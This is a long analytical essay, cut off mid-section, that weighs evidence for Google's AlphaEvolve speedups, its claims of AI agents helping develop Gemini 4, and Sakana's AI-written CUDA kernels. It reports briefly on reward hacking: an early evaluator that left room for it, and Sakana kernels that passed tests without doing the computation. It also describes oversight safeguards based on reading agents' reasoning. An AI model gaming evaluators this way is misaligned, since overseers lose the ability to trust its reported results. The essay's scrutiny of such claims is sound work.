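Another reason not to project faster progress from the result is that Google had already deployed the new heuristic when it announced it. Any contribution to Gemini's progress was therefore already part of the pace outsiders observed, and adding it to a forecast based on that pace would count it twice. Such gains would raise progress above the existing trend only if they became larger or more frequent.

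The best argument for seeing this as self-improvement is the labour saved, more than the 1% cut in training time. The search spared kernel engineers weeks or months of work, and Novikov and colleagues expect them to spend that time on harder problems. If AI could take over many tasks like this one, it might shorten a model's development by far more than 1%, even if each speedup were small.

Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up model development by writing code. Xataka reports that Anthropic's Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its codebase. If writing code took 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI did 80% of that coding instantly, development would take 24% less time. The remaining 76% would be spent on the rest of the coding, waiting for experiments and training runs, and deciding what to try next. AI would have to speed up those parts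 too to shorten development much further.

### Google's account of Gemini 4

By late 2026, Google's leaders were describing AI that did those parts of the work. Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, said on a podcast in September that the feedback loop was starting to show in the company's work. Playtech reports that he cited the release of Gemini versions a few weeks apart as a sign. Release dates are a poor measure, because a company can publish models more often without improving them faster. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) attributes the shorter intervals partly to pressure from competitors.

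Pichai was more guarded in his October interview. He said that AI agents were working alongside researchers on various parts of model development, but that "we are pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which the full loop runs without people.

The most detailed remarks come from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said on the company's podcast on 19 November that AI agents now control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. According to GoogleWatchBlog, the agents test hypotheses, build and train small trial models, and evaluate the results. They do much more than AlphaEvolve did in the tiling search, where people chose the problem and AlphaEvolve only proposed solutions.

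Google DeepMind expects the agents' share of its computing to grow but has not disclosed how large it is. Even with that number, we could not calculate how much faster research goes without knowing how much the agents learn per hour of computing. If agents controlled a tenth of the computing and learned 1.5 times as much per hour as people do, the lab would learn 5% more. If they learned only as much per hour as people, the lab would learn no more than before, though its staff would have more time for other things.

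Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement is still far away, and he described one of the safeguards. During training, Google DeepMind does not reward the agents for what they write in their step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to give them less incentive to make their reasoning look good, so that people can read what an agent intends before it acts. Faisal notes that the podcast did not cover which experiments the agents may run, which steps need a person's approval or how often anyone reviews the work.

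Kavukcuoglu went further in a *Financial Times* interview published ten days later. Mathur reports that he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with the recent jump in Gemini's abilities and said that Google would keep human oversight of the process. He was referring to the four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Xataka reports that he also attributed the faster pace of releases to self-improvement.

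In the interview, he disclosed neither the size of the improvement nor the full training process, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), so readers can't tell whether the agents shortened Gemini 4's development by 2% or by half. A useful figure would compare the time or computing needed to reach the same level of ability with and without the agents' help. This is much harder than timing a kernel, because nobody develops the same model twice.

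According to Xataka, Kavukcuoglu also attributed much of the improvement in Gemini 4 to investments and decisions that Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, which produced results gradually. He has an interest in presenting Google's progress favorably, since the company was trying to show that it had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. His remarks are good evidence that AI agents now do a wider range of work on Gemini than AlphaEvolve did in 2025, but they don't establish how much that work has sped up Google's progress.

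## Who has checked the Gemini result

The kernel figures are far more specific than Kavukcuoglu's remarks about Gemini 4, but like those remarks, they come only from Google. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published a check of either the 23% speedup or the 1% cut in training time. Confidence in the figures therefore depends on Google's own checks, and the white paper gives enough detail to work out roughly what errors each check could have caught.

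### Four checks inside Google

AlphaEvolve's evaluator provided the first check by timing candidate heuristics on real TPUs, so errors in a simulated chip couldn't distort the results. A slow heuristic would have scored badly, and one that needed more fast memory than the chip has would have failed. But the evaluator timed only the kernel. During training, other operations need the same fast memory, and the tiles that are fastest in isolation may leave them too little room. Timing also can't detect changes in the last digits of the output.

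The second check used held-out shapes to catch heuristics that suit only the shapes in the search. *Metal-Sci* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rewrite scientific kernels for Apple chips, shows how badly kernels tuned on some problem sizes can fail on others. GPT-5.5 made a Fourier transform kernel 2.95 times as fast on the sizes used in the search, but on a held-out size the new kernel ran at 0.23 times the speed of the original. Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a statistical sampling routine 10.6-fold, but its kernel gave wrong answers at a held-out size.

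A tiling heuristic is unlikely to cause wrong answers, but it could easily be slow on unfamiliar shapes. Testing on the held-out half of the shapes would reveal that slowness, but not a measurement error that affects both halves equally. For example, if the test always ran the old heuristic first, on a cold chip, the new one would look faster on every shape.

The third check was internal review. Novikov and colleagues thank five people for reviewing the kernel work: Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, Dmitry Lepikhin, Sebastian Borgeaud, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Jeff Dean. None of them co-wrote the white paper, and Borgeaud and Alayrac are among the first names on Google's original Gemini paper. People with that background would probably notice if the baseline was a heuristic no longer in use, or if the kernel's claimed share of training time was far too high, but they would not notice a flaw in the raw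 timings unless they examined the data or reran the test.

"Reviewing" could mean checking the result or reading a draft. Novikov and colleagues thank four people for "verifying and validating the results" of another project, a change to a circuit in a future TPU, and list the reviewers separately. They credit nobody with verifying the kernel result. The difference may only reflect the stakes, since Google can undo a bad choice of tile sizes in minutes but can't change a circuit once it has made the chip.

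The fourth check was use in production. Google's engineers watch their training runs closely. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, describes tools for monitoring training metrics across the TPUs, finding machines that lag behind and tracing hardware errors. A heuristic that crashed the run, visibly slowed it or seriously damaged the model would not have lasted long. But a smaller saving than Google announced could easily have gone unnoticed. If the new tile sizes had cut training time by 0.4% instead of 1%, the team would still have had good reason to keep them. It might also have adopted a heuristic that was no faster than the old one if it was easier to extend to new chips.

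### Measured or calculated

The white paper describes another deployed result in more detail. AlphaEvolve used a simulator to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The simulator replayed historical records of workloads and capacity. The team tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it in all the data centres. Novikov and colleagues write that measurements after deployment "confirmed the simulator results", and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of computing resources.

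"AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery" reports the 23% kernel speedup and "a corresponding 1% reduction" in training time, without explaining how the 1% was obtained. In the announcement post, Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe the speedup as "leading to" the reduction. Novikov told VentureBeat at the time that it "translated into 1% end-to-end savings". All three phrases could describe either a measured reduction or one calculated from the kernel speedup.

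The scheduling rule needed a check after deployment more than the kernel did, because its earlier tests were all simulated. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they measured the 0.7%. The rule was running on the whole fleet, which left no machines on the old rule for comparison, so they may have had to compare periods with different workloads. Still, they report a measurement of the working system. The kernel's timings on real TPUs similarly support the 23%, but the 1% is a claim about whole training runs, which the evaluator never tested.

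Google could have measured the 1% saving by timing training steps. Each step processes one batch of data and updates the model's weights. The steps involve nearly the same work, so engineers can run a few hundred with the old heuristic, then a few hundred with the new one. If individual steps vary by about 2%, the difference between two averages of 200 steps would be uncertain by only 0.2 percentage points, and a 1% saving would stand out. The timings would also include any effects on other operations and any time that chips spend waiting for each other.

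Timing entire runs would not work nearly as well. According to *Gemini 2.5*, when a group of chips fails, training continues at about 97% of its normal throughput until the group recovers. If that happened for a third of one run and none of the next, the first would take 1% longer even with the same tile sizes. Successive Gemini models also differ in design, data and hardware.

Google may instead have calculated the 1%. It would have measured the kernel's share of a training step with a profiler, which records how long each operation takes, then used Amdahl's law to work out the saving from that share and the 23% speedup. This calculation takes minutes, but it carries over any error in the 23% and assumes that time saved in the kernel shortens the whole step by the same amount.

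The assumption that improving one operation speeds up the full calculation has already failed once in AlphaEvolve's work on TPUs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes an effort to speed up calculations on encrypted data. The researchers first had AlphaEvolve work on polynomial multiplication in isolation, and the full calculation got no faster. They then gave it a larger piece of the code and scored each candidate on the time of the full calculation, which fell from 10 milliseconds to 5.6. Like the unsuccessful attempt, the Gemini search scored candidates on the kernel's own running time.

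The 1% saving is strong evidence for the model and chips tested if it was measured, but probably slightly too high if it was calculated, because waiting between chips would use up some of the saving. A measurement is plausible, since engineers normally time a few training steps before they change production code. But Novikov and colleagues mention measurements for the scheduling rule two pages earlier and don't mention similar ones for the kernel, where it would have been natural to do so.

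### Outside assessments

The most careful outside reading of the white paper is *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had also reviewed FunSearch. Davis wrote that the infrastructure gains "do seem impressive", but that he could not evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given". He added that even with more information, he lacked the expertise to judge them reliably. He did not suggest that Google's figures were wrong.

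Davis made more specific requests about the mathematical results. Google had published the statements of the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the best known answer, but not those of the 37 or more on which it did not. He asked for the full list of problems, and for the human time, number of attempts and computing used for both the successes and the failures. Google later provided some of this for mathematics in the study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues, which includes cases where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. Google does not seem to have published a comparable account of its infrastructure projects, though the same questions apply to them.

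Other researchers commented on AlphaEvolve in general but did not discuss the kernel. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a *Nature* news report from the day of the announcement, Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light called the white paper "quite spectacular". Huan Sun of Ohio State University preferred to stay sceptical until a broader community had tested such systems. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, said he would wait for an open-source version.

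Davis had noted by 2 June that the developer Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve like the one Frieder was waiting for. Outsiders can use OpenEvolve to test how well this kind of search works, but to repeat the Gemini experiment they would also need Google's kernel, its old heuristic and its input shapes.

### How far to trust the figures

The best reason to believe Google is that the Gemini team used the new heuristic in its own training. A fault that slowed a run or damaged a model would have harmed the team far more than a favourable line in a white paper could help it. Its engineers could watch the effects and return to the old heuristic if they were dissatisfied. The numbers are also unremarkable. Ordinary autotuning at Google has produced speedups of similar size, and a company that wanted to invent an impressive figure would be unlikely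 to choose 1%.

This argument is better evidence that the heuristic helps than that it saves exactly 1%. The team only had to decide whether the new tile sizes were better than the old ones, and it would have made the same decision if the gain had been much smaller.

Google has kept the code, shapes and timings private, so nobody outside the company could show that the figures were wrong, and the lack of any contradiction is weak evidence that they are right. Google also has a commercial interest in the figures. At the time of the announcement, it was already looking into making AlphaEvolve more widely available, and it now sells the system to cloud customers.

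Selection is a subtler problem. Novikov and colleagues describe four infrastructure projects but don't say how many others they tried. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces of code where a speedup will have as much impact as possible. This means the kernel isn't a typical case.

Selection can also inflate the figures. Suppose engineers tested 20 changes that had no effect on training time, and each measurement was typically off by half a percentage point. The best of the 20 would, on average, appear to save about 0.9%. The kernel's 23% speedup on real chips is too large to be only luck, but luck could account for some of the 1% saving in training time, especially if Google measured it over only a few steps.

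The new heuristic almost certainly made the kernel faster and very likely shortened Gemini's training. The exact figures are less certain, especially the 1% cut in training time, which is less certain than the 23% kernel speedup. A true saving of 0.6% would be consistent with everything else Google has published about the deployment.

Google could settle most of this with little work. If it released the kernel, both heuristics, the list of shapes and the TPU generation, anyone who rented that chip could test the 23% kernel speedup. A table of step times before and after the change would be enough to check the 1% cut in training time. Google may not want to publish the shapes, because they could reveal the dimensions of Gemini's weight matrices and therefore something about its design. It could instead let an outside engineer repeat the timings under a confidentiality agreement.

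### What Google has said since

Google has since repeated the figures without adding evidence. When the company opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) listed the 23% and 1% under the heading "Proven impact at Google" and referred readers to the white paper. "Proven" is too strong for a result that only Google has tested. In July 2026, the company added a note about the general release to the page but left the figures unchanged.

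Two other accounts from 2026 leave the kernel out. In an impact report published that May, Novikov and colleagues list several newer infrastructure results:

- Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next TPUs.
- In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data. Similar work had previously taken people months.
- Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes 20% less data to storage for the same requests.
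- New compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

The last of these is probably the inlining heuristic from Magellan, which made a group of Google programs 8.79% smaller on average. If so, it has better published support than the Gemini kernel, because Chen and colleagues describe the baseline, the programs and the results over several months.

In the July announcement of the general release, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also mention the TPU circuit, Spanner and the compiler work but not the kernel. Both accounts focus on newer results, and the December page still showed the old figures in July, so the omission doesn't amount to a retraction.

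Google has not disclosed how long it used the new tiling heuristic or whether it still does, but it said in its May 2025 announcement that the scheduling rule had been in production for over a year. The best tile sizes change with the chip, so the Gemini team may have replaced the heuristic when it moved to newer TPUs. The original 1% figure could still be correct, but it doesn't establish that Google saves the same amount on Gemini 4.

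### What outsiders can test now

The general release lets outsiders test AlphaEvolve's method, though not the Gemini result. Customers run the evaluator on their own machines and return only the scores to Google, so they can measure each program's speed themselves. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve this way to write GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory compiled, ran and checked the candidates on Frontier's chips. It called the work an encouraging first step, but the announcement gives no speedup for these kernels.

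The encryption study is a better example of what an outside check could look like, though it isn't one itself because all but one of its authors work at Google. They published much more about their work than Novikov and colleagues did about the Gemini kernel. They ran the search on 100 TPU v5e chips, a model that Google Cloud rents out, and got their results within 24 hours. The largest gain was in bootstrapping, which removes the noise that builds up in encrypted data during a calculation. Its running time fell from 10 milliseconds to 4, making it 2.5 times as fast. Two operations from a different encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

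The bootstrapping code is part of Jaxite, an open-source library, and the team submitted its three main changes as public proposals on GitHub. Anyone with a v5e can run the library with and without them, and can read the changes to see where the gain came from. The baseline code, though written by experts, included an unnecessary conversion between number formats. Removing it produced the largest single improvement, from 6.3 milliseconds to 3.5.

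Readers can check the study's arithmetic without a TPU. The study reports that AlphaEvolve made the main routine inside bootstrapping 2.85 times as fast, but its running times, 9.4 milliseconds before and 3.5 after, give a speedup of about 2.7 times. The slip makes little difference to the result. Readers can't check the Gemini speedup this way because Google published only the percentage, not the running times.

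The team also reported that an early evaluator did not test every value in a small lookup table, which left room for reward hacking. The team then extended the test to cover all of them. A programmer still reviews the best program before it goes into the library. Novikov and colleagues mention no such problems with the Gemini evaluator. There may have been none, since AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, but a short account written for an announcement probably wouldn't include them.

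The encryption study makes it more believable that AlphaEvolve can improve TPU code written by experts. It is weaker evidence about the size of the Gemini gain, because AlphaEvolve could rewrite much more of the encryption code. *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that optimize TPU kernels, is another way to compare methods, but like the encryption study, it doesn't test Google's private kernel.

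A closer test would repeat the Gemini experiment with public materials. Researchers could take an open-source matrix multiplication kernel written in Pallas, collect input shapes from several open models, and have AlphaEvolve write a tiling heuristic using half of them. They could then use the other half to compare that heuristic with a public hand-written one and with full autotuning, and also time complete training steps. A large gain would make Google's figures more plausible but wouldn't confirm them, because the old Gemini heuristic may have been better or worse than the public one. If AlphaEvolve found no gain, the public heuristic might already have been close to the best possible.

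## Other results in the same paper: attention code, a chip circuit and a matrix algorithm

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini measurement, but anyone with a laptop can check another result in the same white paper, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The paper also describes faster code for attention, a central step in language models, and a change to a circuit in a future TPU. Of these three results, Google has reported adopting only the circuit change, which probably saved nothing.

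### Attention code on GPUs

A language model uses attention to draw on the rest of a text when it processes a token. It scores the relevance of every other token, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million scores, and moving them to main memory and back is slow. FlashAttention, the most common way to program this step, handles one tile of scores at a time so that the scores stay in fast memory.

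Google's version of FlashAttention is a Pallas kernel, with JAX code around it that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. The XLA compiler translates both through a series of intermediate versions, each adding detail about the chip. AlphaEvolve edited these versions directly, whereas in the tiling search it had written a short function in ordinary source code. Novikov and colleagues consider editing the intermediate versions especially hard because the format is meant for debugging and the compiler has already optimized the code.

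AlphaEvolve optimized one configuration of a transformer that answers queries on GPUs at large scale. It made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. If the kernel took 80% of the combined time, the two together would run 28% faster. If they made up a fifth of the model's total running time, each answer would take about 4% less time. Both shares are invented, because Novikov and colleagues don't report them.

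Edits to the attention code, unlike new tile sizes, changed the calculation itself, so any of them could have made the output wrong. The team therefore ran each candidate on random inputs and compared its output with the unmodified code's.

Random inputs can miss errors that depend on unusual values. To turn scores into weights, the code raises the constant e to the power of each score. With 32-bit numbers, the result overflows once a score passes about 88, so careful programmers first subtract the largest score from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged. If an edit removed that subtraction, the code would run slightly faster and pass every test in which the scores stayed near zero, but it would fail on the first real text that produced a score of 90.

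Human experts dealt with this risk by confirming that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, though Novikov and colleagues don't explain how. The experts could not have examined every candidate so closely, but the random tests were good enough to guide the search, so they had only one program to study.

Novikov and colleagues do not report that Google deployed the faster attention code. They write that the result offers "the potential of incorporating discovered optimizations into existing compilers". In the announcement post, they give the speedup as "up to" 32.5% and mention future savings in computing and energy. In both the paper and the post, they state plainly that the scheduling rule and the circuit change went into use, so they probably chose not to say the same of the attention code.

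The compiler regenerates its intermediate code whenever engineers change the source or update the compiler, which would erase any hand edits. A company serving one model to many users could accept that for a 32% gain, but someone would have to repeat the search and the expert check each time. The tiling heuristic is easier to maintain because it is part of the source code.

The baseline may also have been weaker than the best alternative. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's version with code that Google's compiler had produced from a Pallas kernel, but not with the attention kernels that specialists write by hand for particular GPUs, such as FlashAttention-3 and the ones in Nvidia's cuDNN library. If a hand-written kernel were 1.5 times as fast as the compiler's code, for example, AlphaEvolve's version would take 14% longer than the hand-written one, and a team free to switch kernels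 would gain more by switching than by using AlphaEvolve's edits.

It's also possible that no hand-written kernel suited this model, or that the compiler's code was already as fast as any of them. If so, a 32% speedup would be impressive. Timing one good public kernel on the same GPU and configuration would have settled this with far less work than the search took.

### A circuit change that other tools also found

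Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog. Synthesis software translates the description into logic gates and looks for gates it can remove. AlphaEvolve worked on the Verilog for a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption, not its running time.

AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Neither of Google's accounts describes these bits, so the following example is invented. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the Verilog sets aside 20 bits for it, the top four are always zero, and a designer can remove them without changing any result.

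TPU designers confirmed that the rewritten circuit was still correct, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that synthesis tools "independently caught" the same improvement later in the design process. So the finished chip would probably have had the same gates without AlphaEvolve. The announcement post mentions the upcoming TPU but not the synthesis tools, so someone who read only the post would naturally assume that AlphaEvolve had made the chip smaller or more efficient.

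The right baseline is the circuit synthesized from the old Verilog, since Google would otherwise have manufactured that. The rewrite removes some bits from the Verilog as written, but it seems to remove none from the finished circuit. Neither account gives a figure for the area or power saved.

A team can have good reasons to adopt a change that doesn't improve the final product. Cleaner Verilog is easier to read, and finding waste early spares designers from planning around it. Adoption shows that the designers trusted the rewrite enough to put it in a chip they could not later repair, but it doesn't show that the chip got better. Neither does Google's later statement that it regularly uses AlphaEvolve in TPU design.

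The evidence for the Gemini kernel's speedup is stronger on this point. The evaluator timed the compiled kernel on real TPUs, so no later tool could have produced the same gain without AlphaEvolve.

### A matrix algorithm with 48 multiplications

Each of the 16 numbers in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the standard method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method multiplies combinations of entries from one matrix by combinations from the other, for example (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂). Adding and subtracting the seven products gives the four output numbers.

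Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again for each of the 7 block products, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which combine a real number with a multiple of the square root of −1, so it also works for real numbers.

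The 48 steps came from a search program that AlphaEvolve evolved, not from AlphaEvolve directly. The program starts from random coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator scored each version of the program on the fewest multiplications it reached and on how many random starts reached that number. AlphaEvolve's changes included adding random noise to the coefficients and penalising those far from a whole or half number. The search improved on the best results that Novikov and colleagues knew of for 14 matrix sizes. For 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the known 23 multiplications.

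### How to check it

Google published the coefficients in an online notebook. Each of the 48 products has 16 coefficients for combining the entries of the first matrix, 16 for combining those of the second, and 16 that set how much of the product to add to each output number. The whole algorithm is therefore a list of 2,304 numbers.

To check the list, a program expands all the products and confirms that the unwanted terms cancel. Strassen's smaller method shows how this works. Its formula for the top left output number is

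c₁₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) + a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) − (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ + (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The correct answer is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The term a₁₂b₂₁ appears once, in the last product. The unwanted term a₂₂b₂₂ appears in the first product with a plus sign and in the last with a minus sign, so it cancels. The other unwanted terms cancel in the same way.

For 4 × 4 matrices, there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible terms and 16 output numbers, which makes 4,096 conditions, known as the Brent equations. The total must be 1 in the 64 conditions where the term belongs in the output number, and 0 in the other 4,032. Each total is a sum of 48 small products, so a laptop can check them all in about a second.

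Google's team rounded the coefficients to whole and half numbers before testing them, so the totals are either exactly right or wrong. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses finding a 47-multiplication method as an open problem, requires the same exactness. It rejects any answer with decimal coefficients because a sum of 0.9999999 could be a rounding error or a real mistake.

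Readers can do this check without a TPU, private code or trust in Google. It also covers every possible pair of matrices, unlike the random tests of the attention code. But it only shows that the method works. Readers still have to search the literature to see if the method is new and time it to see if it is fast.

### What outsiders confirmed, extended and traced

In *alphaevolve matrixmul verification*, a programmer using the name phialsbasement confirmed that the matrix algorithm works with 48 multiplications, but found that this implementation ran slower than Strassen's method.

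Davis raised a different objection in June 2025. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so on matrices of real numbers the new method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of its 48 multiplications involved complex numbers. The standard method needs 64, so the new one could be worse.

Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this problem in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by changing the coordinates in which AlphaEvolve's algorithm describes the matrices. The new version still needs 48 multiplications, but all its coefficients are ordinary fractions, and it works in any number system that allows halving. The University of Lille now lists it in its catalogue of matrix multiplication methods.

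*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) turned this into a general procedure. Given an algorithm with complex coefficients, the procedure either produces an equivalent version with fractions or proves that none exists. It recovered the French result and showed that no equivalent of AlphaEvolve's algorithm uses only whole numbers.

Igor Kaporin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reported a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex 4 × 4 matrices in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024), before AlphaEvolve found one. Novikov and colleagues nevertheless call AlphaEvolve "the first method to find" such an algorithm, and Epoch AI gives it the same credit. Kaporin used numerical optimization without a language model, and described a 48-multiplication algorithm in another 2024 paper, *Finding complex-valued solutions to the Brent equations*.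 Kaporin had also found a 32-multiplication method for multiplying a 2 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 one. The white paper counts this case among AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements, with 33 as the previous best.

Kaporin reached 48 multiplications first, but AlphaEvolve found a different algorithm. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's has no equivalent with real coefficients, whereas AlphaEvolve's does, so no change of coordinates can turn one into the other. AlphaEvolve's is more useful in practice because only it leads to a version without complex numbers. Kaporin's published evidence was also less exact, since Kaporin's own check of the algorithm, cited in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, was exact only up to the computer's rounding error.

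Some older methods need even fewer than 49 multiplications, but they work only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In 1968, the mathematician Shmuel Winograd used the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each subtracted product depends on only one of the matrices, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it. A 4 × 4 multiplication then takes 32 main products, plus 8 for the rows of the first matrix and 8 for the columns of the second, or 48 in total. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* gives a program of this kind that needs only 46.

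The identity fails if the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, because the product of two matrices depends on their order. Methods that rely on it therefore can't be applied to blocks, unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the older methods in a footnote and exclude them for this reason. But for two 4 × 4 matrices of plain numbers, 48 multiplications were already enough in 1968.

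### Why it doesn't speed up training

Saving a multiplication helps only if it doesn't require too many extra additions. The counts below for the standard method come from the mathematics blog cp4space (2022), and the other counts come from *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026).

| Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Additions and other steps | Total |
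|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's, applied twice (improved version) | 49 | 156 | 205 |
| AlphaEvolve's, with fractions (2026 version) | 48 | 204 | 252 |

The 204 extra steps are far fewer than the 315 in the French team's first version. But on a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices, the new method still takes more than twice as many steps as the standard one.

On larger matrices, the method can be applied repeatedly, to blocks within blocks. Each time the number of rows, n, quadruples, the work grows 48-fold, so the total is roughly 7.4 × n^2.79 operations. The standard method needs about 2n³, which is more than the new method needs once n passes 500 or so. In the versions in the table, AlphaEvolve's method needs fewer operations than Strassen's only above about 24 million rows, where a single matrix would fill more than a petabyte at two bytes a number. Other versions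 of the two methods first convert the matrices into a different form. For those, the crossover falls to about 4,500 rows if the conversion is not counted, but even at ten times that size AlphaEvolve's method needs only 3.5% fewer operations.

Operation counts also leave out the time spent moving data. Suppose a TPU v5e applied the new method once to two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, treating each as a 4 × 4 arrangement of blocks with 1,024 rows and columns. It would do 48 block multiplications instead of 64, which would cut the arithmetic from 0.7 milliseconds to about 0.52. It would also need 204 additions and similar steps on whole blocks. Each addition reads two blocks and writes one, which moves 6.3 megabytes. All 204 would move about 1.3 gigabytes and take 1.6 milliseconds, roughly nine times the time saved on multiplication. A programmer could merge many of the additions to reduce the copying,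 but would have to cut the copying time ninefold for the new method to match the standard one.

Rounding is another concern because language models often train with 16-bit numbers, and fast methods add and subtract entries before multiplying them. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, found a version of the 48-multiplication method that was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they tested on random matrices. However, Strassen's method has a slightly better accuracy guarantee by one common measure, and the more accurate version needs 284 extra steps instead of 204.

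The result is a small step in theory too. Its exponent of 2.79 improves on Strassen's 2.81, but by 2024 mathematicians had methods with an exponent of about 2.37. In November 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the computer-checked version of the proof covers methods that don't use division, and the result doesn't make computers faster either. Many of the methods with the lowest exponents save work only on matrices far too large for any computer, according to Moran and colleagues.

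Most software doesn't use Strassen's method either, although it has been available for more than 50 years. According to MaplePrimes, the mathematics program Maple generally multiplies matrices the standard way. Novikov and colleagues do not claim that Google uses the 48-multiplication method in training, and the faster Gemini kernel doesn't depend on it.

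## Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer: benchmark speedups that did not hold

A laptop can confirm that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method works for every pair of matrices. Researchers can rarely check GPU kernels this completely, so they run them on sample inputs, compare the outputs with known answers, and time them. In February 2025, three months before Google announced AlphaEvolve, the Japanese company Sakana AI published thousands of AI-written kernels it had tested this way, but some of the fastest had passed without performing the required computation.

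### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Sakana used KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 tasks from Stanford University's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Each task gives a language model a short program in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. The model has to write a faster replacement, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.

Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, which a good kernel merges to avoid writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as the image classifier ResNet.

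The evaluator runs the PyTorch program, called the reference, and the new kernel on the same random inputs. In the original version, the kernel passes if its outputs are within 0.01 of the reference's. The evaluator also times both programs to calculate the speedup. Because the reference provides both the expected outputs and the baseline time, a poorly written one can make both the correctness check and the speedup unreliable.

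The original KernelBench results showed an average speedup of only 1.05x, even with the best model chosen for each task, according to *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### Sakana's claim and its correction

Sakana's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, works much like AlphaEvolve. Several language models translate a PyTorch program into CUDA and then propose faster versions, with the code and timings of earlier attempts in the prompt. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported on 20 February that the system had produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 on those 186 tasks and 1.34 on all 250, including the 64 on which the system failed.

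Sakana publicized much larger speedups. In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Halfacree (2025) reports that the company said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. The claimed speedup was about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal.

Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. Within a day, outside users found that a kernel credited with a 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than PyTorch. If PyTorch took 3 milliseconds, the kernel would take about 9 milliseconds, rather than the 0.02 implied by Sakana's figure.

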